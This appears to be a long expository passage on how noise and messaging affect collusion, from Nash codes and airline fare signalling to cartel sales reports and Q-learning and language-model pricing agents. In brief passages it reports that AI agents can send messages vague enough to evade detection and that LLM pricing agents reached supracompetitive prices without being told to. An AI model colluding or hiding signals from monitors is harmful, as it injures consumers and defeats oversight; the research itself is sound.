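Sellers that have agreed on what their messages mean may still be tempted to depart from that code when transmission errors occur. Hernández and von Stengel (2012), in *Nash Codes for Noisy Channels*, study this problem with a sender and a receiver who both gain only if the receiver identifies the state correctly. The sender has a fixed signal for each state, and the receiver interprets the signal it receives in the way that gives it the highest expected payoff. A code is stable if the sender can't gain by using a different signal.

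One of their examples has two states and three signals: 0, 1 and 2. The sender uses signal 0 for the first state and signal 1 for the second, and the receiver's best reply is to interpret both 1 and 2 as the second state. Signal 1 succeeds 90 per cent of the time, because it sometimes arrives as 0. Signal 2 never arrives as 0, so it always succeeds, and the sender should switch to it for the second state even though the original code doesn't use it.

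A code that gives the receiver the highest possible payoff is always stable, because a switch that helped the sender would help the receiver too. Hernández and von Stengel also prove that every code is stable on a channel that transmits strings of 0s and 1s with independent errors, as long as the receiver gives its best reply and resolves ties consistently. This condition matters because *Nash Equilibrium and information transmission coding and decoding rules* shows that the usual way of building a protocol in information theory doesn't always produce an equilibrium.

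If two agents divide a market by sending a few bits, and both want the message understood, errors would therefore give them no reason to abandon their code. But they could just as easily get stuck with a bad code, since a code's stability does not depend on how well it works. Hernández and von Stengel suggest this may explain why bureaucratic ways of communicating persist. They also note that the gains in *Noisy Talk* depend partly on the receiver identifying errors, which the receiver in their own model cannot do.

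### What a message that nobody sends can show

Silence can also be informative when sending a message would lower the sender's payoff. In *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice* (1992), Ben-Porath and Dekel examine games in which one player can publicly give up some of its payoff before play begins. They find that having this option can lead to the outcome the player prefers, even when the player doesn't use it.

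For example, suppose player 1 in the coordination game with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0 can burn 0.5 in front of player 2 before they choose between A and B.

1. If player 1 burns the money and then plays B, it earns at most 0.5. It could guarantee itself 2/3 by keeping the money and playing A with probability 1/3. So a player 1 that burns money must intend to play A.
2. Player 2 can work this out and will respond to a burning with A. Player 1 can therefore secure 1.5 by burning the money and playing A.
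3. If player 1 keeps the money and plays B, it earns at most 1. So a player 1 that keeps its money must also intend to play A.
4. Player 2 therefore plays A in either case. Player 1 keeps its money and both earn 2.

Silence works as a signal here because player 1 had a better option than silence followed by B. In the evolutionary models, an unused message helps newcomers who send it, whereas here the message has an effect even though nobody sends it.

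The argument also holds when some messages are lost. Suppose player 2 fails to notice that player 1 burned money with probability λ, and in the worst case plays B whenever it notices nothing. Burning the money and playing A then earns player 1 at least 2(1 − λ) − 0.5, which exceeds 1 if λ is below 1/4. If player 2 sees nothing, it doesn't know whether player 1 stayed silent or burned money unnoticed, but it expects A in both cases. In the pigeon example, by contrast, the two explanations for silence imply different states.

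The reasoning takes several steps, and real players may not follow all of them. In *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages* (2017), Blume, Kriss and Weber tested a related situation, stag hunts in which players could pay to send a message. Even a small cost greatly reduced the number of messages, yet groups could still coordinate efficiently about as often as when messages were free. This fits the idea that an unused option to speak can help, but it doesn't prove that subjects reasoned through all the steps.

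Such results mean that a competition authority can't treat an empty message log as proof that communication played no part. But the effect depends on each player knowing that messages are possible and what they cost, and that the others know this too, so it may be weak between sellers' agents that were built separately.

### Vague on purpose

*Ignorance Is Bliss* (Agranov and Schotter, 2012) found in an experiment that deliberate vagueness can help people coordinate. An announcer knew each outcome's payoffs and had to inform a group playing a coordination game. The players all wanted to coordinate, but they earned unequal amounts and disagreed about which outcome was best. An announcer who cared about the group's total payoff could do better by being vague, because this hid the inequality.

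An example with invented figures shows why. Two sellers must choose between two ways to divide their customers. The market is equally likely to be in either of two states. In one state, the first division earns them 9 and 3, and the second earns them 2 and 8. In the other state, the sellers' payoffs are swapped. If the sellers know the state, one prefers the first division and the other prefers the second. If they don't know the state, each expects 6 from the first division and 5 from the second, so both prefer the first.

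A trade association that calls for "a sustainable structure" without giving figures might have this effect, but only if the sellers are equally ignorant. A seller that knows the state would see which division suits it and could push for that one.

Vagueness is less useful when sellers have to guess what a hint means. Suppose a rival that understands the hint plays grim trigger, while one that misses it always defects. Patient sellers need less confidence that a rival understood the hint before they try grim trigger, so they can use vaguer hints than less patient sellers can, even hints that rivals usually miss.

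The hint may also not point to a single price. If it fits three prices equally well and two sellers each pick one independently, they match a third of the time. Later rounds let them correct the mismatch, but each failed attempt loses sales and may look like undercutting.

### The airline fares of the early 1990s

American airlines found a way to make such attempts at almost no cost. In December 1992, the US Department of Justice sued eight large airlines and the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which collected their fares and distributed them to airlines and reservation systems. Each fare could carry a first ticket date, when sales at that fare began, and a last ticket date, when they ended.

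According to the government, the airlines used these dates to negotiate. An airline would post a higher fare that took effect some weeks later and watch whether the others posted the same. If they did not, it could postpone or withdraw the increase before losing any customers. Airlines could also use fare codes to link one route to another. If a rival was discounting on a route important to an airline, the airline could discount on one of the rival's routes and give both fares the same code and end date, to suggest that the two discounts should end together.

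The airlines denied wrongdoing and all settled without a trial, so no court decided whether the advance announcements amounted to an agreement. The settlements, the last of which a court approved in 1994, barred most of these announcements and codes.

A single posted fare was ambiguous because it could be a plan, a test of demand or a proposal to competitors, like the price increase that Brown & Williamson announced and withdrew in the cigarette case. The airlines could resolve much of this ambiguity by revising their postings until they matched, and the dates and codes made each posting more specific. If the government's account is right, the announcements helped the airlines coordinate because rivals could understand them, and their other possible meanings gave the airlines a defence.

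Vagueness helps colluders when it hides a conflict between them, or when it reduces their risk of punishment more than their chance of understanding one another. It keeps them from coordinating when a message has several plausible readings, a wrong guess has serious consequences and they can't easily try again. In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) report that some AI agents can also send messages vague enough to escape detection but clear enough for a partner to understand.

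## Messages that report what rivals did

The airlines could see one another's posted fares, but in many markets a seller agrees the price that matters privately with a large customer, and rivals never see it. The handshake and the electronic mail game are about how sellers arrive at a high price, but members of a running cartel already know the plan and use messages mainly to check that everyone is keeping to it.

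The producers of lysine, an amino acid added to animal feed, ran such a cartel in the early 1990s. Each company phoned or mailed its sales volumes to Kanji Mimoto of the Japanese producer Ajinomoto, who prepared monthly scorecards and a spreadsheet for the cartel's quarterly meetings. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy from companies that had sold less. Awaya and Krishna write that cartels in other industries, including citric acid and graphite electrodes, also seem to have relied on exchanging sales figures. They add that American sugar refiners met every week.

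Firms that send each other messages reporting what rivals did are colluding explicitly. Tacit colluders have to infer cheating from what they can observe, so comparing the two shows how much noisy observation limits tacit collusion and how much of that effect messages can reverse.

### Secret price cuts and price wars

In Stigler's model, a seller can't tell a rival's secret price cut from weak demand. If it never reacts to poor sales, rivals can undercut it safely, but if it reacts to every bad week, it will start price wars when no rival has cut its price.

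Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) how a cartel can operate when firms can't see each other's output. Researchers have since used their market model to test learning algorithms. Each firm chooses how much to produce and sees the market price, which depends on total output and random demand. The firms restrict output until the price falls below a trigger level, then produce at the competitive level for a fixed number of periods before restricting output again.

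No firm cheats in equilibrium, so when the price falls below the trigger, every firm knows that weak demand caused it. They fight the price war anyway, because if they let the low price pass, each firm could produce more next time and blame demand. Price wars help sustain collusion in this model, so an outsider cannot conclude from one that the cartel has collapsed.

### What false alarms cost

This example adds false alarms to the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. In each round that both sellers cooperate, both see a false alarm with probability φ. A defection always sets off the alarm. Both sellers play grim trigger, so the first alarm ends cooperation for good, and each earns 1 per round from then on.

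Let V be a colluding seller's average payoff per round, with later rounds discounted by δ. It earns 3 today. From tomorrow it earns V if there is no alarm and 1 if there is one:

V = 3(1 − δ) + δ[(1 − φ)V + φ],

which gives

V = 1 + 2(1 − δ)/[1 − δ(1 − φ)].

A seller that defects earns 5 today and 1 afterwards, an average of 1 + 4(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

δ(1 − φ) ≥ 1/2.

False alarms increase the incentive to cheat, just as a lower discount factor does. Each one ends collusion even though no one cheated, so agents expect less future profit from colluding and have less to lose by cheating.

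| False-alarm rate φ | Lowest δ for grim trigger | Payoff at δ = 0.9, permanent price war | Payoff at δ = 0.9, two-round price war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.53 | 2.38 | 2.84 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 1.71 | 2.49 |

False alarms mainly reduce patient sellers' profits. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, sellers can still collude at a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, but they lose almost two thirds of what collusion without false alarms would add to the competitive payoff of 1. Once half of all cooperative rounds set off an alarm, no discount factor is high enough to sustain collusion.

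The last column shows how much of this loss comes from the harshness of grim trigger. A one-round price war would be too short to deter cheating, since a cheater gains 2 today and would lose at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 tomorrow. Two rounds are enough at all three false-alarm rates, and the sellers then keep most of their profit. Sellers therefore lose less with more lenient strategies, provided those strategies still deter cheating.

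Missed defections also make collusion harder to sustain. If a defection goes unnoticed with probability μ, grim trigger requires δ to be at least 1/[2(1 − φ) − μ]. With both error rates at 20 per cent, the threshold is 0.71, compared with 0.63 when φ is 20 per cent and no defections are missed.

Noise also makes collusion riskier to attempt. Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, derive how confident a player must be that its partner will play grim trigger before playing it too is worthwhile. The formula assumes that each player's action produces a signal that may be wrong, that both players see both signals, and that any bad signal ends cooperation. Applied to the game above at δ = 0.75, it gives a required probability of 20 per cent without noise, 34 per cent if one signal in twenty is wrong, and 57 per cent if one in ten is.

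### When only one seller sees the alarm

In Green and Porter's market, everyone sees the same price and knows when a price war should begin. Sellers that see only their own sales lack this shared signal. Dvorak and Fehrler note that grim trigger is then no longer an equilibrium if both players are certain to use it, even when the players are patient.

Suppose both sellers are sure to cooperate in the first round, and one of them has poor sales. It knows that its rival cooperated, so the poor sales must be a false alarm. If false alarms reach each seller independently 5 per cent of the time, it is also 95 per cent sure that its rival received none and will keep cooperating. A price war would end a profitable relationship for no reason, so a patient seller ignores the alarm. But if sellers ignore alarms in the first round, cheating in that round goes unpunished.

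Players can get around this problem by randomising at the start, so that an alarm might really mean the rival is a defector. Sellers can also announce poor sales, so that both know what only one knew before and they can start and end the price war together.

Sellers must have a reason to report honestly. A seller that profits from punishing its rival will make false accusations, and one that loses from punishing will not report a bad week. For reports to be truthful, Dvorak and Fehrler therefore require the punisher to be indifferent between punishing and continuing to cooperate.

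In the game above, an accusation could lead to two rounds of punishment. The accuser undercuts in one round while the accused keeps its price high, and both compete in the next. Ignoring discounting, the accuser earns 5 + 1 = 6, the same as from two rounds of cooperation. The accused earns 0 + 1 = 1 and accepts this because refusing would restart the punishment. Losing the accusation would be damaging, because the accused would see an unannounced price cut and might take it for cheating.

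Honest reporting can be easier to arrange with three or more firms. In the model of Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima (1998), the cartel's treatment of a firm depends on the other members' reports, so no firm can improve its own treatment by lying. According to Awaya and Krishna, Kandori and Matsushima proved a folk theorem for players who can communicate, as did Olivier Compte in a separate paper the same year. Under this theorem, players who are patient enough can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone.

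Neither paper showed that the messages were necessary. Takuo Sugaya later proved a folk theorem without messages that holds even when monitoring is very poor. In his proof, very patient players pass information through their actions. A seller could, for instance, use its price in certain weeks as a code. Noisy observation therefore does not rule out tacit collusion if the sellers are patient enough. Real firms have limited patience, so messages can still make a difference for them.

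### Why reports that nobody can check may still work

In *On communication and collusion* (2016), Awaya and Krishna hold the firms' patience fixed and ask what sales reports add. Each of the two firms sees only its own sales, as in Stigler's model, and could report false figures.

The argument depends on how the two firms' sales move together. Suppose customers' travel costs vary from week to week. If both firms charge the same price, they sell similar amounts whether travel is cheap or expensive. If one charges less, their sales diverge sharply when travel is cheap, because customers can easily switch, and stay similar when travel is expensive. Similar prices therefore produce closely correlated sales, and a secret price cut weakens the correlation.

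Without messages, neither firm can observe this correlation, because doing so requires both firms' sales figures. Awaya and Krishna show how this limits tacit collusion by considering a simple form of cheating, in which a firm cuts its price and keeps it low permanently. If each firm's sales are noisy, the rival can barely detect the cut from its own sales, so cheating is profitable whenever the firms are earning close to monopoly profits. Tacit collusion therefore can't sustain profits that high.

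With messages, both firms charge the monopoly price and report their sales after each period. They continue as long as the reports roughly agree, and otherwise stop cooperating. A firm that undercuts its rival can lie about its own sales, but it doesn't know which figure would match the rival's report. If sales are noisy enough and their correlation across firms is sensitive enough to prices, profits come close to those of a monopolist.

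The reports must be simultaneous, or at least sealed. A cheater that heard its rival's figure first could simply repeat it.

Noise in sales weakens tacit collusion because each firm learns less from its own sales, but it strengthens collusion through reports because a cheater finds it harder to guess the rival's sales figure. Awaya and Krishna show this for certain market conditions and don't claim that it holds in every market.

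*Private Monitoring and Communication in the Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Awaya, 2021) presents a simpler version. In one example, each player receives a private signal on average once every five units of time, whatever either player does. A player's own signals therefore reveal nothing about what its partner did, and without messages both always defect. But their signals fail to match ten times as often when one player defects as when both cooperate. If the players report their signals, treat a mismatch as a sign of defection, and can change their actions often enough, they can achieve about 89 per cent of the gain from full cooperation.

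The players report truthfully because lying would make a mismatch more likely. Even a player that has just defected and received a signal believes there is a 75 per cent chance that its partner received one too. Telling the truth therefore gives the defector its best chance of going unnoticed, although its report still helps to expose it.

Reports can also make price wars less necessary. *Facilitating collusion by exchanging non-verifiable sales reports* argues that firms can use them to shift market share back after an unexpected swing, as the lysine producers did when a company that had exceeded its quota bought from the others. The reports can help firms collude even if all the figures become public later. *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion* (Spector, 2020) also finds that unverifiable sales reports may make collusion easier.

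Competition authorities tend to be less concerned about aggregate figures. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *Information exchange in cartels*, explain why. If firms learn only the industry's total sales, perhaps through a third party, they can't tell which firm cut its price. This doesn't hold when there are only two firms, because each can subtract its own sales from the total to find its rival's.

### Garbled reports

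All these models assume that reports arrive intact. In Awaya's version, both players also see every message, so they always agree on whether there was a mismatch. The following illustrative calculation, which does not come from a published model, drops the first assumption and then the second.

Suppose each seller's sales are high or low with equal probability, regardless of prices. The two sellers' sales differ in 2 per cent of rounds if both cooperate and in 40 per cent if one undercuts the other. The sellers report "high" or "low" at the same time, and a mismatch starts a price war. Each report is independently flipped with probability ε, and for now both sellers see the same reports, including any errors. Payoffs are again 3, 0, 5 and 1, with δ = 0.9.

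| Message error ε | Mismatch if both cooperate | Mismatch if one undercuts | Payoff, permanent war | Payoff, mildest war that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 40% | 2.69 | 2.89 |
| 0.05 | 11% | 42% | 2.00 | 2.28 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 44% | collusion fails | collusion fails |

Reports were valuable because mismatches were rare among honest sellers. Even a few errors make these false alarms far more common, while hardly changing how often cheating produces a mismatch. In this example, collusion fails at an error rate of about 8 per cent. Patient sellers in the handshake calculation could tolerate a much higher error rate because they needed the message only once, rather than in every round.

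The sellers could send every report three times and go by the majority. If errors are independent, this cuts the error rate from 5 per cent to 0.7 per cent and raises the payoff under a permanent war from 2.00 to 2.53. Repetition won't help if a language-model agent misreads its own sales record and sends the same wrong figure three times.

Now suppose that each seller knows its own report and only the rival's can arrive wrong. One seller may then see a mismatch while the other sees none. At ε = 0.05, if both sellers are honest and one sees a mismatch, there is only a 30 per cent chance that its rival has seen one too. Like the seller with poor sales, it therefore has a reason to ignore the mismatch. The sellers need a way to establish that both know a price war has begun, and the electronic mail game showed how hard this can be over a channel that loses messages.

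A cartel faces a different choice when reports are lost. If it treats a missing report as a mismatch, every loss causes a false alarm. If it ignores missing reports, a member that cheated can stay silent and blame the channel. The cartel can ask for the report again, but it must eventually punish silence, or members will withhold any figures that reveal cheating.

### When noise rules collusion out

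*Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (2007), by Yuliy Sannikov and Andrzej Skrzypacz, identifies conditions under which noise prevents collusion entirely. Two firms choose their output and see a noisy market price, as in Green and Porter's model. Information arrives continuously, and the firms can adjust their output very often. As the time between adjustments shrinks toward zero, even the best collusive equilibrium earns the firms no more than competing would.

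This is surprising because quick reactions ought to make cheating less attractive, but they are based on very little information. Suppose that cheating for a month would move the average price by two standard deviations. Cheating for a day would move that day's average by only 2/√30, or about 0.37 standard deviations. A test that raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time would have about a 64 per cent chance of detecting a month of cheating and about a 10 per cent chance of detecting a day of it. To deter someone from cheating for a day, the threatened price war has to be very severe, and false alarms then trigger it so often that they cancel the gains from collusion.

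Waiting a month before judging doesn't solve the problem if the firms can watch the price during the month. A firm that sees a high price for the first three weeks knows the cartel will probably pass the test, so it can cheat in the fourth. The firms also can't limit the punishment to the cheater, because the market price doesn't reveal who overproduced. Individual sales reports might help them identify the cheater, which would give them another reason to collude explicitly.

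This result may apply to pricing software because it can react within minutes, but only where its data are as noisy as in the model. If rivals post their prices online and customers pay those prices, there is little noise.

In *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Mallesh Pai, Aaron Roth and Jonathan Ullman (2014) consider games with many players in which one player's action has only a small effect on the signals that everyone receives. They found that, for a fixed discount factor, play must then stay close to an equilibrium of a single round, and that messages can't overcome this limit.

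Suppose that in the game above, a defection changes the probability of any pattern of signals, across all players, by at most 2 percentage points. The defector gains at least 1 today. At δ = 0.9, all later rounds together carry 0.9/0.1 = 9 times the weight of today's, and payoffs lie between 0 and 5, so the defector can expect to lose at most 0.02 × 9 × 5 = 0.9, which is less than the gain and means no threat can deter the defection.

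Awaya and Krishna point out that this limit holds for explicit as well as tacit collusion. Sellers can use messages to combine what they have seen, but they have nothing useful to report if even the combined signals barely change when someone cheats. Awaya and Krishna's own limit on tacit collusion depends instead only on what each firm can learn from its own sales. Reports matter most in markets between these two limits, where neither firm can detect cheating alone but both together can.

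### When a cartel gains from knowing less

Better information can also make cheating more profitable. Some cartels have tried to keep members' sales and prices hidden from one another. Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky's *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (2018) shows that this secrecy can raise a cartel's profits when each firm has a home market that the others are supposed to stay out of.

A firm that sees its rivals' figures can detect when they enter its market, but it also learns when entering theirs would be most profitable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a seller would gain 8 by entering its rival's market when demand there is strong and 2 when it is weak, and that the two are equally likely. The price war that follows would lose it 6. If the seller knows the state of demand, it enters when demand is strong. If it doesn't, its expected gain is only 5, less than the loss from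 the price war, so it stays out.

An accurate sales report can either deter cheating or help a cartel member time it. Last quarter's figures may serve a cartel better than today's, because they still expose past cheating but reveal less about current demand. A competition authority therefore can't assume that publishing market data will always help collusion, or that hiding it will always prevent it.

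### What people do when actions are noisy

In the laboratory experiments relevant to these models, any noise affects actions or the signals about those actions. Messages arrive exactly as sent, so the experiments don't test the garbled reports described above.

Antonio Arechar, Anna Dreber and colleagues (2017) let people state their intended action in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the computer sometimes carried out the opposite one. A partner who believed the message could therefore recognise an accidental defection. Most participants told the truth, although lying carried no penalty. The messages raised cooperation when its return was high and reduced it when its return was low. Similarly, chat stopped helping in the experiment by Vespa and colleagues once cooperation was only barely an equilibrium.

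Dvorak and Fehrler varied what players could see and when they could talk. Players met a new partner for each of seven games, and after every round the game continued with a probability of 0.8. Each action produced a signal that was correct 90 per cent of the time, and the signal determined the payoffs. Under perfect monitoring, players also saw their partner's actual choice. Under imperfect public monitoring, both players saw only the signals, and under private monitoring, each had only their own signal of the partner's action. Players could not talk, could chat before the first round, or could chat before every round.

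With perfect monitoring, one conversation at the start was enough to keep cooperation high and stable. A later study, *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), reports that this conversation raised cooperation by 53 percentage points. With imperfect monitoring, cooperation also started high after a first conversation but then fell steadily. It remained stable only when players could talk before every round, according to the abstract of the working paper, *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty* (2018).

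This fits the distinction between choosing an outcome and reporting what happened. Players need to choose a plan only once, but noise gives them something new to clear up after every round. The working paper found clear evidence that players exchanged private information, as the theory of sales reports assumes. Talk also made them more lenient and forgiving. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 94 to 100 per cent of players used such strategies when they could talk every round. The false-alarm calculation shows why leniency helps so much in a noisy game, although lenient players are also easier to exploit.

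*Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information* (Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024) tested whether people can use a mismatch between signals as Awaya and Krishna's firms do. Signals about actions were wrong 20 per cent of the time. In one version of the game, the two signals were always identical if both players chose the same action and independent if they didn't, so a mismatch proved that someone had defected. In the other, the signals were always independent. Everyone saw both signals, as though sellers had already exchanged honest reports. Partners could also chat for two minutes before each game.

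With correlated signals, a grim trigger based on mismatches requires a continuation probability of at least 0.54. Cooperation with independent signals requires 0.81. The experiment used 0.8, so Bao and colleagues expected more cooperation with correlated signals. Among the 136 people they analysed, the cooperation rate was 78 per cent with correlated signals and 79 per cent with independent signals.

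People understood the clue. An estimated 56 per cent of those with correlated signals based their play on mismatches, and most of these never cooperated again after seeing one. With independent signals, about three quarters kept cooperating whatever they saw. Over the first five rounds of the later games, cooperation fell by 19 percentage points with correlated signals and by 9 points without them. Players punished mismatches because a mismatch proved that someone had defected, and punishment was frequent because some players did defect.

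In theory, clearer evidence of cheating helps sustain cooperation because it deters everyone from cheating. Some players in this experiment cheated anyway, and ambiguous evidence kept the others out of many price wars. The case with independent signals was so close to the threshold for cooperation that the advantage the theory predicts for correlated signals may have been hard to detect. The players also had no reports to falsify, so the experiment tests only whether people use the information once they have it.

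### People paired with a language model

Anwar and Georgalos adapted Dvorak and Fehrler's design to test whether talk also works with an AI partner. Their 234 participants played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a continuation probability of 0.8. Three groups knew they were playing against GPT-5.2. One couldn't chat, one could chat before each game, and one could chat before every round. A fourth group chatted with another person before every round. Unlike in the original design, neither actions nor messages were noisy.

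| Partner and chat | Participants | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 54 | 45% |
| GPT-5.2, before each game | 72 | 81% |
| GPT-5.2, before every round | 54 | 83% |
| Person, before every round | 54 | 69% |

One conversation raised the human participants' cooperation rate from 49 to 84 per cent, and talking before every round added less than one percentage point to that. Everyone could already see what had happened, so the players didn't need to report past moves and used the talk only to agree to cooperate. Even without chat, the model had cooperated in the first round of nearly every game, so the increase came from people becoming more willing to trust it.

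The comparison between partners is less certain. People had two minutes per chat with the model but only 40 seconds with each other, and the two groups played in different laboratories. In the last three games, the difference in participants' own cooperation was no longer statistically significant. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that the most common strategy was to respond in kind to a human partner and to cooperate unconditionally with the model, but each accounted for only about 40 per cent of participants. They warn that cooperation was so high that few rounds could distinguish these strategies.

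The responses to defection are more informative about noisy markets. Without chat, the model almost always punished a defection. The punishment lasted 2.4 rounds on average, in games of about five rounds, and in roughly 60% of cases it continued to the end of the game. People punished less often and for less time, and when they could chat before every round, they left about two thirds of defections unpunished. Counted together, people and the model carried out only half of their threats to punish when the partner defected, but kept nearly all their promises to cooperate.

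Every defection in this experiment was real, so an agent that punished one was responding to actual cheating. In a market with false alarms, an agent that punishes to the end of the game would behave much like grim trigger, which in the worked example loses almost two thirds of the collusive gain when one round in five looks like cheating. Regular messages might make such an agent more forgiving, but no group in this experiment combined an AI partner with noisy actions.

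## Pricing algorithms that observe prices but exchange no messages

Unlike the agents in the GPT-5.2 experiment, which could talk and faced no noise, simulated pricing algorithms exchange no messages but can face noise. Each algorithm observes only market data, usually earlier prices and its own sales, so a price must serve as both an invitation to collude and evidence of cheating.

### How a learning algorithm comes to punish

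A Q-learning program works from a table. Each row is a situation it can recognise, such as the two prices that it and its rival charged last period, and each column is a price it could charge now. The cell where they meet holds an estimate of all the profit, present and discounted future, that this choice will bring. After every period the program updates the cell it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit earned + δ × highest estimate in the new situation).

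The learning rate α is the weight on the latest result. Suppose α = 0.15, δ = 0.95 and the old estimate is 200,000. If the program earns 11,250 and reaches a situation whose highest estimate is 210,000, the estimate rises to about 201,600. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, less often as time passes.

A pricing program isn't told that it has a rival, but its inputs include the rival's last price, so it can learn that undercutting leads to low profits later. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let identical Q-learning programs compete in a market where each saw the other's past prices exactly. On a scale where competition is 0 and a perfect cartel is 100 per cent, their profits reached about 85 per cent. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price,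 the other cut its price too, then both gradually returned to the high price. So the programs had learned to punish undercutting, rather than simply failing to discover that it was profitable.

### A noisy price that every seller sees

In *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021) put the same kind of program in Green and Porter's market, where firms can't see each other's output. In their version, production costs nothing, and the price equals a demand figure, either 290 or 310 with equal probability, minus the two firms' total output. If the firms competed, each would produce 100 units and earn 10,000 on average. In a cartel, each would produce 75 and earn an average of 11,250. If the price is 20 lower than expected, either demand was weak or the rival produced 20 more units. About a third of the possible prices are ambiguous in this way.

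Across 1,000 simulated markets, the programs ended up earning 76 per cent of the cartel's extra profit. They had learned to start price wars when the price fell, whether the cause was weak demand or cheating, as firms do in Green and Porter's model.

However, the programs remembered only one period, so they could not count the rounds of a price war. If a program produced the competitive output whenever the price was low, the price would stay low and the price war would never end. The programs learned to make each punishment mild enough for the price to recover a little. The next punishment was then milder, and the price war gradually ended.

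To find out how much the noise mattered, Calzolari and colleagues also simulated markets with constant demand and markets in which firms could see each other's output. The table shows what share of the cartel's extra profit the programs earned.

| | Demand constant | Demand varies |
|---|---|---|
| Firms see each other's output | 84% | 80% |
| Firms see only the price | 90% | 76% |

With varying demand, hiding the rival's output lowers the figure from 80 to 76 per cent. This drop understates the effect of poor monitoring, because hiding output also reduces the number of situations a program has to learn about, from 225 when it sees both outputs to 37 when it sees only the price. Calzolari and colleagues suggest that having fewer situations helps the programs to learn and coordinate, which would explain why, when demand is constant, they earn more if they see only the price. After allowing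 for this, the researchers estimate that imperfect monitoring lowers the figure by about 9 percentage points.

With much larger demand shocks, the programs still earned 72 per cent of the gain from collusion when they saw only the price, compared with 84 per cent when they saw outputs. Calzolari and colleagues estimate that imperfect monitoring reduced the programs' share by about 17 points. That estimate is less reliable because it reuses the constant-demand figures from the first set of simulations, in which firms had fewer output levels to choose from.

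Programs that remembered three periods of prices instead of one earned only 65 per cent, probably because their tables were much larger and took longer to learn. Adding firms had a modest effect, with programs earning 73 per cent when there were three firms and 67 per cent when there were four.

These results come from identical programs that needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. When Calzolari and colleagues paired each trained program with a new rival, profits fell from 75 to about 40 per cent of the cartel gain and took a few thousand periods to rise back above 60 per cent. Much of what a program had learned was therefore specific to its old rival.

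Coordination was also easier under this kind of noise because both firms saw the same price and could start a price war together. Calzolari and colleagues leave shocks to individual firms for later work.

### High profits without punishment

In Green and Porter's model, noise makes collusion less profitable. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a financial market and found that noise reduced collusive profits only up to a point, after which more noise increased them.

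Traders who know what an asset is worth can profit by buying when it is cheap, but heavy buying drives the price up towards its true value. A cartel of informed traders would therefore trade less than competing traders. In the main simulations, two Q-learning traders know the value of a new asset each period and remember last period's price and value. Noise traders place random orders, and another group of investors responds to the price but not to news about the asset. The informed traders see only the price that results from everyone's orders.

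The simulations produced two kinds of collusion. When random trading was light and this last group was large, last period's price was a fairly clear sign of whether the informed traders had held back, and the programs learned to punish aggressive trading. After Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more aggressively for one period, both programs traded aggressively in the next, and both earned less. A cartel in this market would earn about 10 per cent more than competing traders, and the programs earned about 75 per cent of that extra profit. When Dou and colleagues removed last period's price from the programs' data, the punishment disappeared and the extra profit fell to zero.

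Dou and colleagues found that as random trading increased, prices revealed less and the programs' extra profit shrank. When random trading increased further, the extra profit grew again, but the programs no longer punished each other for trading aggressively. When Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade aggressively, it gained at the other's expense, and the other did not respond at all.

In the second mechanism, bad luck can make a program give up aggressive trading even when it is more profitable. In an invented example, cautious trading earns 10 and aggressive trading earns 12 on average, but random orders raise or lower the aggressive profit by 50. A program that starts with the correct estimate of 12 for aggressive trading, and gives each new result a weight of one tenth, will revise the estimate to 17 after a good result and to 7 after a bad one. At 17 it keeps trading aggressively,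 so later results pull the estimate back down. At 7 it switches to cautious trading and stops collecting the results that would correct the estimate.

Dou and colleagues found that occasional random choices did not correct this when noise was strong, though in principle they should. Both programs assigned too low a value to aggressive trading, so both traded less aggressively, and together they earned more than they would have by competing. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning, and refer to the two kinds of collusion as "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity".

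When few investors ignored news, over-pruning also occurred at both the low and the high level of random trading tested, because informed traders then have to trade so cautiously that prices reveal little. Greater patience helps programs that punish, as repeated-game theory predicts, but makes little difference to over-pruning, while adding traders weakens both mechanisms.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling any of this collusion, because the word implies a secret agreement and the Wharton paper's abstract describes behavior without agreement, communication or intent. Economists do not require an agreement for tacit collusion, so the objection is weak where the programs punish traders for competing. It is stronger for over-pruning, where nothing deters a trader from competing and each program misjudges what would be profitable. Dou and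 colleagues accept that over-pruning may not count as collusion in Calvano and colleagues' sense, but it harms other traders about as much.

Noise can also lower prices among programs that don't monitor their rivals. *Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021) studies such programs as they experiment with prices. When the experiments give clear results, the programs tend to raise and lower prices at the same time. Each then underestimates how many customers it would lose by charging more alone, and prices end up above the competitive level. When the results are noisy, the programs don't change prices together, and prices approach the competitive level. The effect of noise without monitoring therefore depends on which mistake the learning method makes.

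### Language models that see the price record

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer gave language-model agents the record of past prices and had them set prices for competing sellers. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, without hundreds of thousands of periods of practice and without being told to collude. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went, and the agents' behaviour suggested that they were trying to avoid price wars. Prices also stayed high when demand changed randomly, but each agent still saw its rival's exact price, so the experiment did not test the effect of poor monitoring.

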